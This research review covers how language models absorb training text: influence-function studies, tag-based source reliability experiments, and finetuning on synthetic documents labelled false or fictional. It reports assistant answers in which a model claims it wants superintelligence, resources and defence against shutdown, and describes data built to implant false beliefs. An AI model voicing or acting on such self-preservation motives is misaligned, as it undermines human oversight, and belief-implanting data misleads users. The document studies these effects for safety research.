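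| Answer | Related texts | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade some harm for more helpfulness | About AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Working out a babysitter's pay | Contain a calculation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Completing a search program | Contain computer code | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Explaining where a bullet goes without gravity | About physics or bullets | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Naming who took the Ring to Mount Doom | About *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |

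Six texts are too few to draw conclusions from small differences, and Grosse and colleagues consider some of the listed texts probably spurious. Still, the large model's advantage appears mainly where the answer requires a skill or an abstract idea. For simple facts, even the smallest model drew on texts about the right subject. For famous quotations, the top 100 texts for every model contained nearly identical passages. A small model may therefore learn harmful content from much the same texts as a large one if that content is a plain fact or a fixed phrase.

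The largest model still learned from wording as well. Grosse and colleagues repeated the search using only the lower, middle or upper third of its layers. For an answer in which the assistant said it wanted to "survive and thrive", the top-scoring text in the upper layers was about business management and contained the same phrase. In the middle layers, an article on why machines might resist being switched off scored highly. On average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers. A large model might therefore learn the idea behind a condemned text in some layers and its vocabulary in others.

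The size of the scores is harder to interpret. A score of 1 means adding one copy of a text would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. In the smallest model, an article about Nickelback scored 2.57 for the parody answer, a thirteenfold increase. In the largest model, the Brexit spoof scored 0.096, an increase of about 10%. The top texts scored lower in the largest model than in the smallest for every query where the paper gives both scores.

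The large model didn't necessarily learn less overall. The small model probably gave the name of a rock group a very low probability in an answer about Canadian politics, so any text that made the name more likely would have improved its predictions a lot. The large model may have predicted such words better already and learned about satire from many more texts. The scores can show which texts matter most within one model, but they are a poor measure of whether uptake grows with size.

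### Warnings that support a power-seeking answer

Some of the queries were answers in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. When a user asked "What are your goals?", it said it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans. When another user asked it to plan paperclip production like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent", it proposed defending its factory from attempts to shut it down. The paperclip question refers to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at the expense of everything else.

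In the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts again matched the answers mostly on words. One was about a computer game in which players gather resources and defend themselves, and another repeated the word "paper" hundreds of times. Grosse and colleagues report that in the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts for both answers were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. In one, the author explains that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it's turned off, and presents this as a danger that computer scientists need to address.

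Such warnings are nevertheless estimated to make the power-seeking answers more probable. Copying can't explain this, because Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training data. The coffee article describes in the third person what a badly designed machine would do, while the assistant expresses similar motives in the first person. For the article to help a model predict that answer, the model must learn a pattern of behaviour and apply it to a new speaker. Large models would do this if they learned reusable content from a text regardless of how it was framed. Other researchers have since tested this possibility by pretraining models on stories of misaligned AI.

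For the paperclip answer, the evidence is more mixed than the summary suggests. The paper prints the top five texts in full:

- a review of a video game about making paperclips
- a philosophical argument that people may be living in a computer simulation
- an interview about abolishing suffering
- an article on how a self-aware AI might hide its abilities
- an essay on why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power

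The last two describe dangerous behaviour, and the game review criticises the single-minded pursuit of a goal. The simulation argument and the interview are not warnings about AI, but they come from the same area of futurist writing, so part of the influence may come from the general topic rather than from descriptions of how a dangerous AI acts.

The finding also doesn't show that the large model ignored the authors' disapproval. The paperclip prompt asks for the plan of a superintelligent agent, and someone who agreed with every warning in the articles could still use them to answer it. The articles may therefore have taught the model how such an AI behaves without making it more inclined to behave that way. This explanation is harder to apply to the question about goals, which doesn't ask the assistant to play a role. But a larger model wrote both answers, and the scores only estimate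 what would make those answers more probable, not what the four models would have said.

The ranking also depends on what people write. Most articles about power-seeking machines are cautionary, so warnings could fill the top of the list even if an approving article would have had ten times the effect. Grosse and colleagues also looked only at texts with positive scores. Any warnings that made the power-seeking answers less probable would have negative scores, so they would not appear in the lists.

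Another query suggests that writing about AI risk can also support good answers. A user asks whether the assistant would accept slightly more harmful responses in exchange for more helpful ones, and the assistant calls this a terrible idea. In the largest model, the top text for this refusal discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from causing damage. Two others in the top six are about aligning AI with human goals and about the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI. Writing about AI risk thus ranks highly both for this refusal and for an answer that seeks power. Perhaps the model learned from such writing how people discuss AI risk, and could use that knowledge to write either answer.

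### Word order and negation

Grosse and colleagues mostly searched existing data for influential texts, but in one experiment they wrote the training sentences themselves. They made up a claim that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored many versions of that sentence by how much each would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was".

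Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence, as long as it kept its meaning and the name came last. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. The models therefore responded to more than the presence of a name. But when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence also fell sharply. The remaining influence was the same after the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it seems to have come from the name alone.

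The same happened with translation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 on a query that required translating English into Mandarin. With the order reversed, the passage scored 0.030, not much more than the Mandarin sentences alone (0.020). The pattern was similar at other sizes.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network's lower layers represent the words it has already processed, while its upper layers predict the words that come next. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent the name but does little to help the upper layers produce it.

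If this also holds for frames, the position of a warning should matter even in large models. "It is a lie that people from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job" teaches the model to produce the insult after a rejection. "People from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job, which is a lie" teaches it to add a rejection after the insult. Neither sentence directly trains the model to avoid the insult when the prompt doesn't mention lies.

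The obvious test would be to add "not" to the Astrobia sentence and see whether the sentence still made Zorald Pfaff a more probable answer. Grosse and colleagues don't mention negation in their discussion of the experiment; they report only that "semantically meaningful changes" reduced the influence. Replacing one office or country with another changes what a sentence is about, so a drop in influence after that change doesn't guarantee a drop after adding "not", which changes whether the author accepts the claim.

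### How far the scores can be trusted

An influence function describes small changes around a model's final parameters. It can't capture how a network reorganises during training, so it may miss how a model learned to recognise warnings. Grosse and colleagues also included only part of each network, leaving out the attention mechanism that passes information between words. This is a serious gap for a question about stance, because attention is how a phrase like "it is a lie" affects the words that follow. They chose the queries by hand, so nobody knows how often the contrast between small and large models would appear in a random sample.

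Looking only at the most influential texts can also mislead. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, so much of it came from texts that nobody inspected. Grosse and colleagues also usually set aside texts whose influence came mostly from a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. Some may have been errors, but the filter could also hide real cases of learning from wording.

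Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such scores against actual retraining in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences that contained that property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have been responsible, so a good influence function should rank them near the top.

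One pattern involved words that usually need a negation, such as "anymore" in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, which is close to guessing. The table shows the best result of three influence methods in models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Share of the top ten texts that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few" rather than "there are all" | up to 86% |
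| Words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" matching its subject | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Many of the other top texts were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could provide indirect support. The results were worse for facts. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten texts for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. For "himself" and "herself", a simple search for matching words did better than all three influence methods, finding the right kind of sentence every time.

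A text can therefore score highly because it mentions relevant topics, even if it lacks the information that seems to explain its influence. The articles on AI risk might have scored highly because they discuss AI, goals and humans, not because they describe machines that seize power. Sindlinger and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Kowal and colleagues, which found that standard influence scores tend to pick out texts about the general concepts in a query rather than the specific trait under study.

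Comparing a text's scores for two similar sentences is part of the solution. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a text's score for an incorrect sentence from its score for a nearly identical correct one, which cancels out much of what the two sentences have in common. For "himself" and "herself", and for words that need a negation, ranking texts by their score for the correct sentence alone did not work well enough.

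The same method could test for stance. Researchers could write an endorsing and a condemning version of an article on power-seeking AI, and score each for an answer that seeks power and one that rejects it:

contrast(z) = score(z, seeks power) − score(z, rejects power)

If models become more sensitive to stance as they grow, the endorsing version's contrast should exceed the condemning version's by a wider margin in larger models. If large models also learn the behaviour from warnings, the condemning version's contrast should stay above zero. Both could be true at once. Grosse and colleagues point out that testing edited texts takes little compute once the curvature has been computed, so this test would require no retraining.

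Sindlinger and colleagues used only the two smaller GPT-2 designs, with roughly 125 and 350 million parameters, and trained the larger one on more text. Their results are therefore a check on the method but provide little evidence about the effect of size. Influence scores could be more or less reliable in a model with 52 billion parameters.

### Do small and large models respond to data in the same way?

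Developers often test a change to their training data on a small model before they train a large one. This works only if both models respond similarly to the change, which seems to conflict with the finding that small models learn from words and large ones from themes.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that small and large language models usually respond similarly to differences in training data. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from methods for selecting useful data. They then measured each model's prediction error on six test sets and checked whether the collections that helped small models also helped the largest.

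Even models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest model, generally agreed with it closely, including on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Agreement was weaker on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models.

Khaddaj and colleagues also estimated the effect of individual training examples, but in models that classify images. They used small models to predict how the largest would respond to changes in its training set, and compared the predictions with the results. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used a model 1,000 times smaller, though both correlations are low. The images that helped or hurt most also tended to be the same across sizes. But image classification has no equivalent of a quotation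 or a warning.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Khaddaj and colleagues changed whole collections of training text and measured average error, while Grosse and colleagues ranked individual passages by their effect on one answer. If developers added a lot of satire to a training set, a small model might learn the names and phrases that satirists like to use, while a large one might learn how satire works. Both would then predict new satire better, so comparing their average errors would show agreement even though the models had learned different things.

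The two studies also cover different model sizes. The largest language model in the first has 760 million parameters, and the smallest in the second has 810 million. A change that happens mainly between 1 and 50 billion parameters would not appear in the work of Khaddaj and colleagues.

High agreement wouldn't rule out growing sensitivity to stance even within their range, because a correlation measures only whether two models' results rise and fall together. In the invented example that defined the stance gap earlier, the small model's uptake was 0 points from no harmful text, 9 from condemned text and 10 from endorsed text. The large model's was 0, 20 and 40. The correlation is 0.91, although the large model is far more sensitive to the author's attitude. A developer who tested the three versions of the data on the small model would rank them correctly for the large one, but would conclude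 that the author's attitude made almost no difference.

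## Do larger models learn less from sources that have proved unreliable?

Influence scores estimate what a model learned from texts already in its training data. A more controlled method is to write texts in which one source is reliable and another unreliable, then measure how much a model learns from each. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this with invented names in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). The content of a Wikipedia article usually helps a model predict more of the web than the content of a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A model that picked up on this difference during training might learn more from a sentence on Wikipedia than from an equally informative one on 4chan.

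### One alias in two stages

The researchers finetuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of their names with aliases made of random letters. Some of the training texts are definitions that link an alias to a name. Each definition starts with one of two tags, which are also random strings ("mivtor" and "kesuld" in the examples below).

| Stage | Definition | What the training questions imply |
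|---|---|---|
| One | mivtor xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen, born in the 1st century BC |
| One | kesuld abc Socrates | abc was a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century |
| Two | mivtor bgn Darwin | No questions |
| Two | kesuld qwe Curie | No questions |

In stage one, the answers about an alias always fit the person named in a "mivtor" definition and never fit the person named in a "kesuld" definition. The definitions and questions appear in separate training documents, so the model has to connect them. Linking xyz to Cleopatra, as a mivtor definition does, helps the model answer questions about xyz, while linking abc to Socrates, as a kesuld definition does, misleads it.

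Stage two introduces new people and aliases, with definitions but no questions. The definitions under both tags are now correct, meaning that the test treats bgn as Darwin and qwe as Curie. In the paper's illustration, the trained model outputs "scientist" for bgn and "king" for qwe. "King" is a sensible guess for an unknown person because the data contains many royals.

There are six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In stage one, the researchers train the model on five of them and keep the sixth for testing. In stage two, they use all six for testing. They replace exact dates with centuries or decades so that a birthday cannot identify someone. Each tag covers 1,000 people in stage one and 320 in stage two.

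After stage two, the model more often correctly answered questions about aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and plot them as curves averaged over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people. The difference was larger when they asked for the identity directly, as in "What is the name of bgn?", although accuracy was lower overall. It also appeared in a second dataset, about films, books and other creative works, but was smaller there on the ordinary questions.

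This effect is called implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually produce it with algorithms designed for the purpose, but here it arose from ordinary next-token training.

### Why the second stage matters

A gap in stage one alone would not be surprising, because learning the reliable definitions reduces the model's error on the training questions. But the model must still have learned some of the false links in the unreliable definitions, because it answered questions about their aliases slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition.

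In stage two, the model no longer has this incentive. No training question mentions bgn or qwe, so linking bgn to Darwin more firmly than qwe to Curie does nothing to reduce the training error. The model only has to predict the definitions, and its errors on the two kinds of definition were nearly identical. The tags are random strings, so they meant nothing to the model before stage one, and the test questions don't contain them. The same kind of text therefore affected later answers differently because of what the model had learned about its tag.

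This is close to the stance gap, with reliability in place of attitude. Accuracy on "mivtor" aliases minus accuracy on "kesuld" aliases corresponds to E(N) − C(N). Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked about aliases the model had never seen, which gives a baseline like B(N). Accuracy on these is above zero because some questions, such as those about a person's gender, have few possible answers.

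The gap grew as the tags became more informative. When half of each tag's definitions were correct, the model treated the tags alike and learned definitions according to whether they fitted the questions. When "mivtor" was right 95% of the time and "kesuld" wrong 95% of the time, the model learned false "mivtor" definitions more than true "kesuld" ones. For the false "mivtor" definitions, the tag's overall record had more effect than the five training answers that contradicted the tag.

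One result doesn't fit the idea that the model ranks sources by trust. In stage two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked for names, the model did better on aliases with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag, though one would expect an unknown source to fall between a reliable and an unreliable one. The researchers are unsure why this happened. When they combined the two stages into one, the model learned the reliable definitions best.

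### More knowledge or more sensitivity?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models of different sizes. Larger models answered more questions correctly and showed a wider gap between the tags. The gap first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On the harder questions about creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

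This looks like good evidence that larger models learn more selectively. The researchers themselves are more cautious, because the test requires knowledge that larger models are more likely to have. Suppose a model has learned that bgn is Darwin but doesn't know what Darwin did. It will fail the question about bgn's occupation, whatever tag the definition had. Let k be the share of questions that a model can answer about people under their real names, and let u₁ and u₂ be the shares of aliases it learned from reliable and unreliable definitions. If we ignore lucky guesses, the measured gap is roughly

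gap ≈ k(u₁ − u₂)

In a hypothetical example, two models each learn 50% of the reliable aliases and 30% of the unreliable ones. The small model knows 20% of the facts and the large one knows 60%. The gap between reliable and unreliable sources is then 4 points for the small model and 12 for the large one, although both are equally sensitive to the tags.

Prior knowledge also matters in stage one. To learn that "kesuld" is unreliable, a model must already have learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. A small model that has learned little about Socrates can't detect the conflict between the definition and the answers, so it has less chance to learn which source to discount. Asking for the name behind an alias avoids the first problem, because the definition contains the name, but not this one. A fairer comparison would use only facts that every model in the series has learned. Dividing each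 gap by an estimate of k would also help, and the experiment's group of people with their real names left in could provide that estimate.

A toy version of the experiment requires no world knowledge. Each alias stands for a whole number from 0 to 99, and each question asks whether that number appears in a list of eight. The researchers trained a model with the design of the 70-million-parameter Pythia from scratch on 8,000 aliases. Over 50 runs, they found a weak but significant effect of the tags in stage two. So a model far below 1 billion parameters can learn to discount a source, and the threshold in the Pythia series may only reflect how much those models know about famous people. But the researchers trained only one size on the toy task, so we don't know whether sensitivity grows with size when knowledge plays no part.

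The effect in the toy version also depended on how much the model needed the definitions. With more training questions per alias, accuracy could easily reach 99%, but reliable definitions then stopped making a difference in either stage, presumably because the model could work out each number from the questions alone. A small image classifier also showed the effect, in a version of the task with grids of handwritten digits. It almost never saw the same image twice, so the effect doesn't require repeated passes over the same data, which the text experiments used.

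Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, in *Taken out of context*. Their training data described 60 fictional chatbots, each in two conflicting ways, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained unattributed descriptions, which agreed with TechNews in a set share of cases. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

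| Cases in which TechNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

A source that was right three times out of four supplied 92% of the model's answers, more than the 75% expected if the model had only copied the proportions. But the test shows only which description the model tended to repeat. The model may have learned the BusinessNews version just as thoroughly but not used it when the question named no source. Attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description, for example by answering as the chatbot would, were inconclusive.

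Berglund and colleagues used only one model size in this test. In another experiment, which had no unreliable sources, small models could recall a chatbot's description about as well as large ones after enough training, but were worse at acting on it. A comparison of source preferences across model sizes would therefore need to measure more than recall.

### Aligned gradients or selective retrieval?

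Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms for implicit meta-learning. The first, the gradient alignment hypothesis, relies on the same comparison of gradients as influence functions, but without the correction for curvature. Training on "mivtor bgn Darwin" helps the model answer the question about bgn's occupation to the extent that the gradients of the two texts point the same way. The hypothesis is that stage one moves the parameters to a region where the gradients of reliable definitions and their questions do point the same way. Earlier work found that training in small batches tends to lead to regions where different batches have similar gradients, which could explain how ordinary training reaches such a region.

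To test the hypothesis, the researchers computed the average

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of definitions, m the number of questions for each, and ρ a measure of how similar two gradients are. They did this after stage one for the people reserved for stage two, before the model had trained on any text about them. Gradients for "mivtor" definitions already pointed more in the direction of those for their questions than the "kesuld" gradients did, whether ρ was the inner product or the cosine of the angle between them.

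When ρ was the squared distance between the gradients, the difference disappeared or reversed. The researchers think this is because the gradients for reliable definitions were longer. Longer gradients can be farther apart even when they are better aligned. For example, two arrows of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees have tips 2 units apart, while two arrows of length 1 at a right angle have tips about 1.4 units apart. A longer gradient also means a larger step, so part of the effect may be that the model learned more from each reliable definition.

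Results from varying the batch size also support this explanation. If small batches cause the alignment, larger ones should weaken the effect, and they did in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. The effect practically vanished when the whole dataset was in a single batch, although the trend may reverse at a batch size of 32. If larger batches also weaken the effect in pretraining, this could work against the effect of model size, because developers often train larger models with larger batches.

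The second mechanism is selective retrieval. In stage one, the model might store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. New definitions with the same tags would then be stored in similar places, and the model would keep using those with the reliable tag and neglecting the others. On this account, the model could have stored the link between qwe and Curie, and a different prompt might retrieve it.

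If selective retrieval is right and the model suppresses "kesuld" definitions when it answers, its internal activity should show which aliases had that tag. In a 2024 summary with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov reports that a probe, a simple classifier, could not detect the tag when definitions were in the usual order of tag, alias and name, even though the effect was present, and concludes that selective retrieval is wrong or at least incomplete. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way.

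A more intuitive account is that the model learns that "mivtor" means "is" and "kesuld" means "is not". It would then read the second definition as "qwe is not Curie" and have no reason to answer as if qwe were Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this as an interpretation of the result, not an explanation. Training rewards the model for predicting the string "qwe is not Curie", but doesn't require it to answer later questions consistently with that string. They also tried plain "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags, with mixed results. If understanding the tags were all that mattered, the familiar words should have worked at least as well as the random tags.

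### A tag after the name

Word order in a definition matters a great deal. The researchers tried all six arrangements of tag, alias and name. The effect was clear when the name came last, as in "mivtor bgn Darwin" or "bgn mivtor Darwin". When the name came before the alias, the model mostly failed to learn the link. The influence scores for the invented president of Astrobia depended similarly on word order.

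The arrangement most relevant to condemned text is "bgn Darwin mivtor", where the tag comes at the end. Like a condemnation that follows an insult, the tag comes too late to change the model's error on "Darwin", so any difference has to come from predicting the tag itself. The tag had no significant effect on direct questions about names. It had a weak effect on the ordinary questions, which was very unlikely to be chance (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸). A warning at the end of a harmful passage might therefore still affect what a model learns from it, but probably much less than one at the beginning.

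### Famous names and technical language

The tags in these experiments had only the meaning that training gave them. Slocum and colleagues tested signs of credibility that a model would already know from pretraining. They took the synthetic documents that had made Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims and had the AI model Claude revise them, changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third to nobody in particular. These changes did not affect how far the finetuned model accepted the claims.

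A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered acceptance on some tests. The drop was largest where the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and the false version of events. Those descriptions are highly technical, so documents in everyday language may have prepared the model less well for the test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. For both reasons, the drop is hard to interpret as a loss of trust.

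Other features of the documents mattered much more. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved one aspect at a time. The largest gains came from making the documents consistent with the false claim and having them state it more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less, even though some of the originals contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

The test compared versions from credible and neutral sources, but included none from a source with a bad reputation. Also, 40,000 documents may be enough to convince the model regardless of who wrote them, which would make any difference between the versions hard to see. Slocum and colleagues also found that the false claims took hold equally well or better in larger models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. But they didn't vary credibility in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether larger models are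 more sensitive to a source's credibility.

### Why might a tag work where a famous name does not?

One difference is that the tags were a much stronger signal of accuracy than the name of a university, which appears on the web in careful articles, advertisements and jokes. In the main tag experiment, text tagged "mivtor" was always right and text tagged "kesuld" was always wrong, and the effect shrank as the tags became less informative. The tag was also a fixed string in a fixed place, and the model had just learned its meaning over 20 passes through the data.

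A more basic difference is that training rewards usefulness rather than credibility. A "kesuld" definition was useless for predicting the other texts in stage one. The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues all supported the same claim, so learning it from one document helped the model predict thousands of others, whoever wrote them. If models learn more from text that looks useful for predicting other text, they should learn a great deal from such documents. This would also explain why consistency mattered so much more than famous names. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to add documents from a second institution whose claims the rest of the data regularly contradicts.

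*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting information in a prompt prefer the more credible source, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse this preference. It also reports that instructions in the prompt don't fully prevent the reversal.

Models also respond inconsistently when told how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the source's stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 responded about equally to all the stated levels. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a source's answer even when told that the source was never right, which should have ruled that answer out.

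The tag experiment shows that a model can be more selective about text in its prompt than about text it is trained on. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt next to the questions, the model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable tag, including new definitions. When the definitions were separate training texts, the model still absorbed some of those with the unreliable tag.

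### Reliable sources that quote harmful claims

A source's reliability is its record over many texts, while an author's stance can change within a sentence. Suppose a careful newspaper reports that a manager told a tribunal that people from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job. A model that learns more from reliable sources would give this article more weight than a forum post. Ideally, it would learn that the manager said this, but if it merely gives more weight to whatever the newspaper prints, it may also associate people from Dunmarsh more strongly with laziness.

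This could be a common problem, because harmful claims are often condemned in newspapers, court records and textbooks, while people who endorse them are more likely to post them on forums. A model that trusts reliable sources more would then learn more from condemned text. The result with 95% reliable tags gives some reason for concern, because the model learned false definitions from the trusted source more readily than true ones from the distrusted source.

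A model might instead learn to treat a phrase such as "It is a lie that" as a tag in its own right. Implicit meta-learning would produce this only if the words after the phrase were of little use for predicting other text. They are often quite useful, because people tend to deny claims that others keep repeating. Learning a denied claim about Dunmarsh, for example, helps a model predict the posts that repeat it.

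The problem is worse for dangerous information that is true. A chemistry textbook may warn readers never to mix two substances and explain exactly what happens if they do. The explanation is accurate and helps predict other writing about chemistry, so we shouldn't expect a model that learns more from useful text to learn less from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that implicit meta-learning may be a reason to remove some information from training data, such as information especially useful to malicious actors.

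A variant of the two-stage design could test stance directly. The same fictional author would write every definition, asserting that some aliases refer to particular people and denying that others do. In stage one, the answers to the questions would match the assertions and contradict the denials. In stage two, the author would assert and deny new links, without any questions. Because the author would be equally reliable throughout, any difference between asserted and denied links in stage two would have to come from the stated attitude. Running this on several model sizes, using only facts that all of them know, would separate growing sensitivity to stance from growing knowledge.

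## Does labelling a document false or fictional change what training on it teaches?

A developer who wants to keep a false or harmful document in a training set can label it in plain words, for example by opening it with "Nothing in this article happened." A model can interpret this label from the start, unlike the random tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments, which gained meaning only through training. Yet in finetuning experiments, such labels have often done little to stop a model from treating a document's claims as true afterwards. This is partly because of how training scores a labelled document.

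### What the loss rewards

Next-token training tries to reduce the loss. For a document, this is the sum, over all its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. If a document consists of a label w followed by content c, the loss splits into two parts:

−log p(w, c) = −log p(w) − log p(c | w)

The first part rewards the model for predicting the label, and the second for predicting the content given the label. As with the condemned sentence about Dunmarsh, the label can change how surprising the content is, but it doesn't change which words count as correct.

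The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used averaged about 500 tokens. If a document of that length began with a 60-token warning, the other 440 tokens, or 88%, would still train the model to predict the content. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to accept an unlabelled false claim after 1 to 5 million tokens of supporting documents. Ten thousand of the labelled documents would contain 4.4 million tokens of content, so the warnings would barely reduce the model's exposure to the claim.

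The warning's share of the loss also shrinks during training, because warnings resemble each other and soon become easy to predict. Suppose the loss starts at 3 per token, for a total of 180 on a 60-token warning and 1,320 on 440 tokens of content. If it later falls to 0.1 per token on the warning and 2 on the content, the totals are 6 and 880, so the content accounts for more than 99% of the remaining loss.

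Neither part of the loss measures what the model says when a user later asks about the claim and no label is present. A model that states the claim only after a label could therefore do as well in training as a model that states it with or without one.

### Documents marked as fiction

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested which of these results from finetuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The labelled documents had a passage before and after the text saying, in several strongly worded sentences, that the events were imaginary and that nobody should take the account as real. There were four scenarios:

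- The singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics.
- An invented dentist, Brennan Reeve Holloway, has a practice in Portland.
- Twenty-four invented novelists have the lives and books that the documents describe.
- Fifty other invented things, each from a different field, exist as described.

For each of the first two, Penman finetuned the model on about 10,000 documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, for 656 steps. Each novelist and each of the fifty other subjects had its own short run of 20 steps, on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it, at a learning rate ten times higher. (The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters.)

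The model then answered questions about the claims, with no label in the prompt. An AI judge counted an answer as absorbing the claim if it asserted the claim or took it for granted, for instance by making up opening hours for the dentist. The judge counted an answer as resisting the claim if it was coherent and treated the content as false. The table gives the share of answers counted as resisting.

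| Scenario | Trained on unlabelled documents | Trained on labelled documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% |
| Fifty other subjects | 7% | 12% |

The labels helped only with the fifty mixed subjects, by 5 percentage points. With the dentist, the model resisted less after training on labelled documents than on unlabelled ones, although the unlabelled result is very uncertain (the 95% interval is 20 points either way). In the two long runs, the model drifted towards belief as it saw more documents, and labelling them hardly slowed the drift.

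These figures come close to measuring a stance gap, with a fiction label in place of condemnation. The gap is about zero, except for the dentist, where it is in the wrong direction. The figures don't give the condemned-text effect, because Penman reports no resistance score for the untrained model. Failing to resist also doesn't always indicate belief, since some answers were incoherent. The study used only one model size, so it can't show whether the gap changes with scale.

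Penman suggests that labels may fail because they make up so few of a document's tokens. The way the loss is computed only partly supports this. A warning as long as the article would cut the content's share of the tokens to half, but training would still reward the model for predicting the false account at each of the 440 content tokens.

Slocum and colleagues had earlier run a similar test, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as their default model. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

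None of these had much effect on the model's belief in plausible falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, but they did weaken its belief in egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. It either didn't use this ability during training or used it and learned the claims anyway.

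The Sheeran claim is also outlandish, but the labels made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Perhaps labels affect a larger model more when it already has good reason to doubt the claim. But the two studies used different claims, labels and scoring, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. The results do show that a 70-billion-parameter model can still neglect a label it understands, at least when the claim is plausible.

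### Why learning spreads beyond the label

A toy model helps to explain when learning stays tied to a label. The claim's score is the log-odds that the language model will state it. Before training, the score is b without the label, and the label raises it by a. Training can change the score by s whether or not the label is present, and by a further t only when it is.

- score after the label = b + a + s + t
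- score without the label = b + s

Every training document has the label, so the loss depends only on the first score. Raising s lowers the loss exactly as much as raising t does, so gradient descent raises both equally. Half of what the model has to learn then carries over to questions without a label.

Suppose b is −4, a probability of 2%, and training continues until the score after the label is +4, or 98%. If the label is irrelevant (a = 0), the score has to rise by 8. Half of that goes into s, which brings the score without the label to 0, a probability of 50%. If the label already raises the score by 6 (a = 6), training has to add only 2, and the score without the label rises by 1, to −3, a probability of about 5%. Real networks don't divide changes so neatly, but the toy model predicts that the less surprising a label makes the content, the less training should change the model's behaviour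 when the label is absent.

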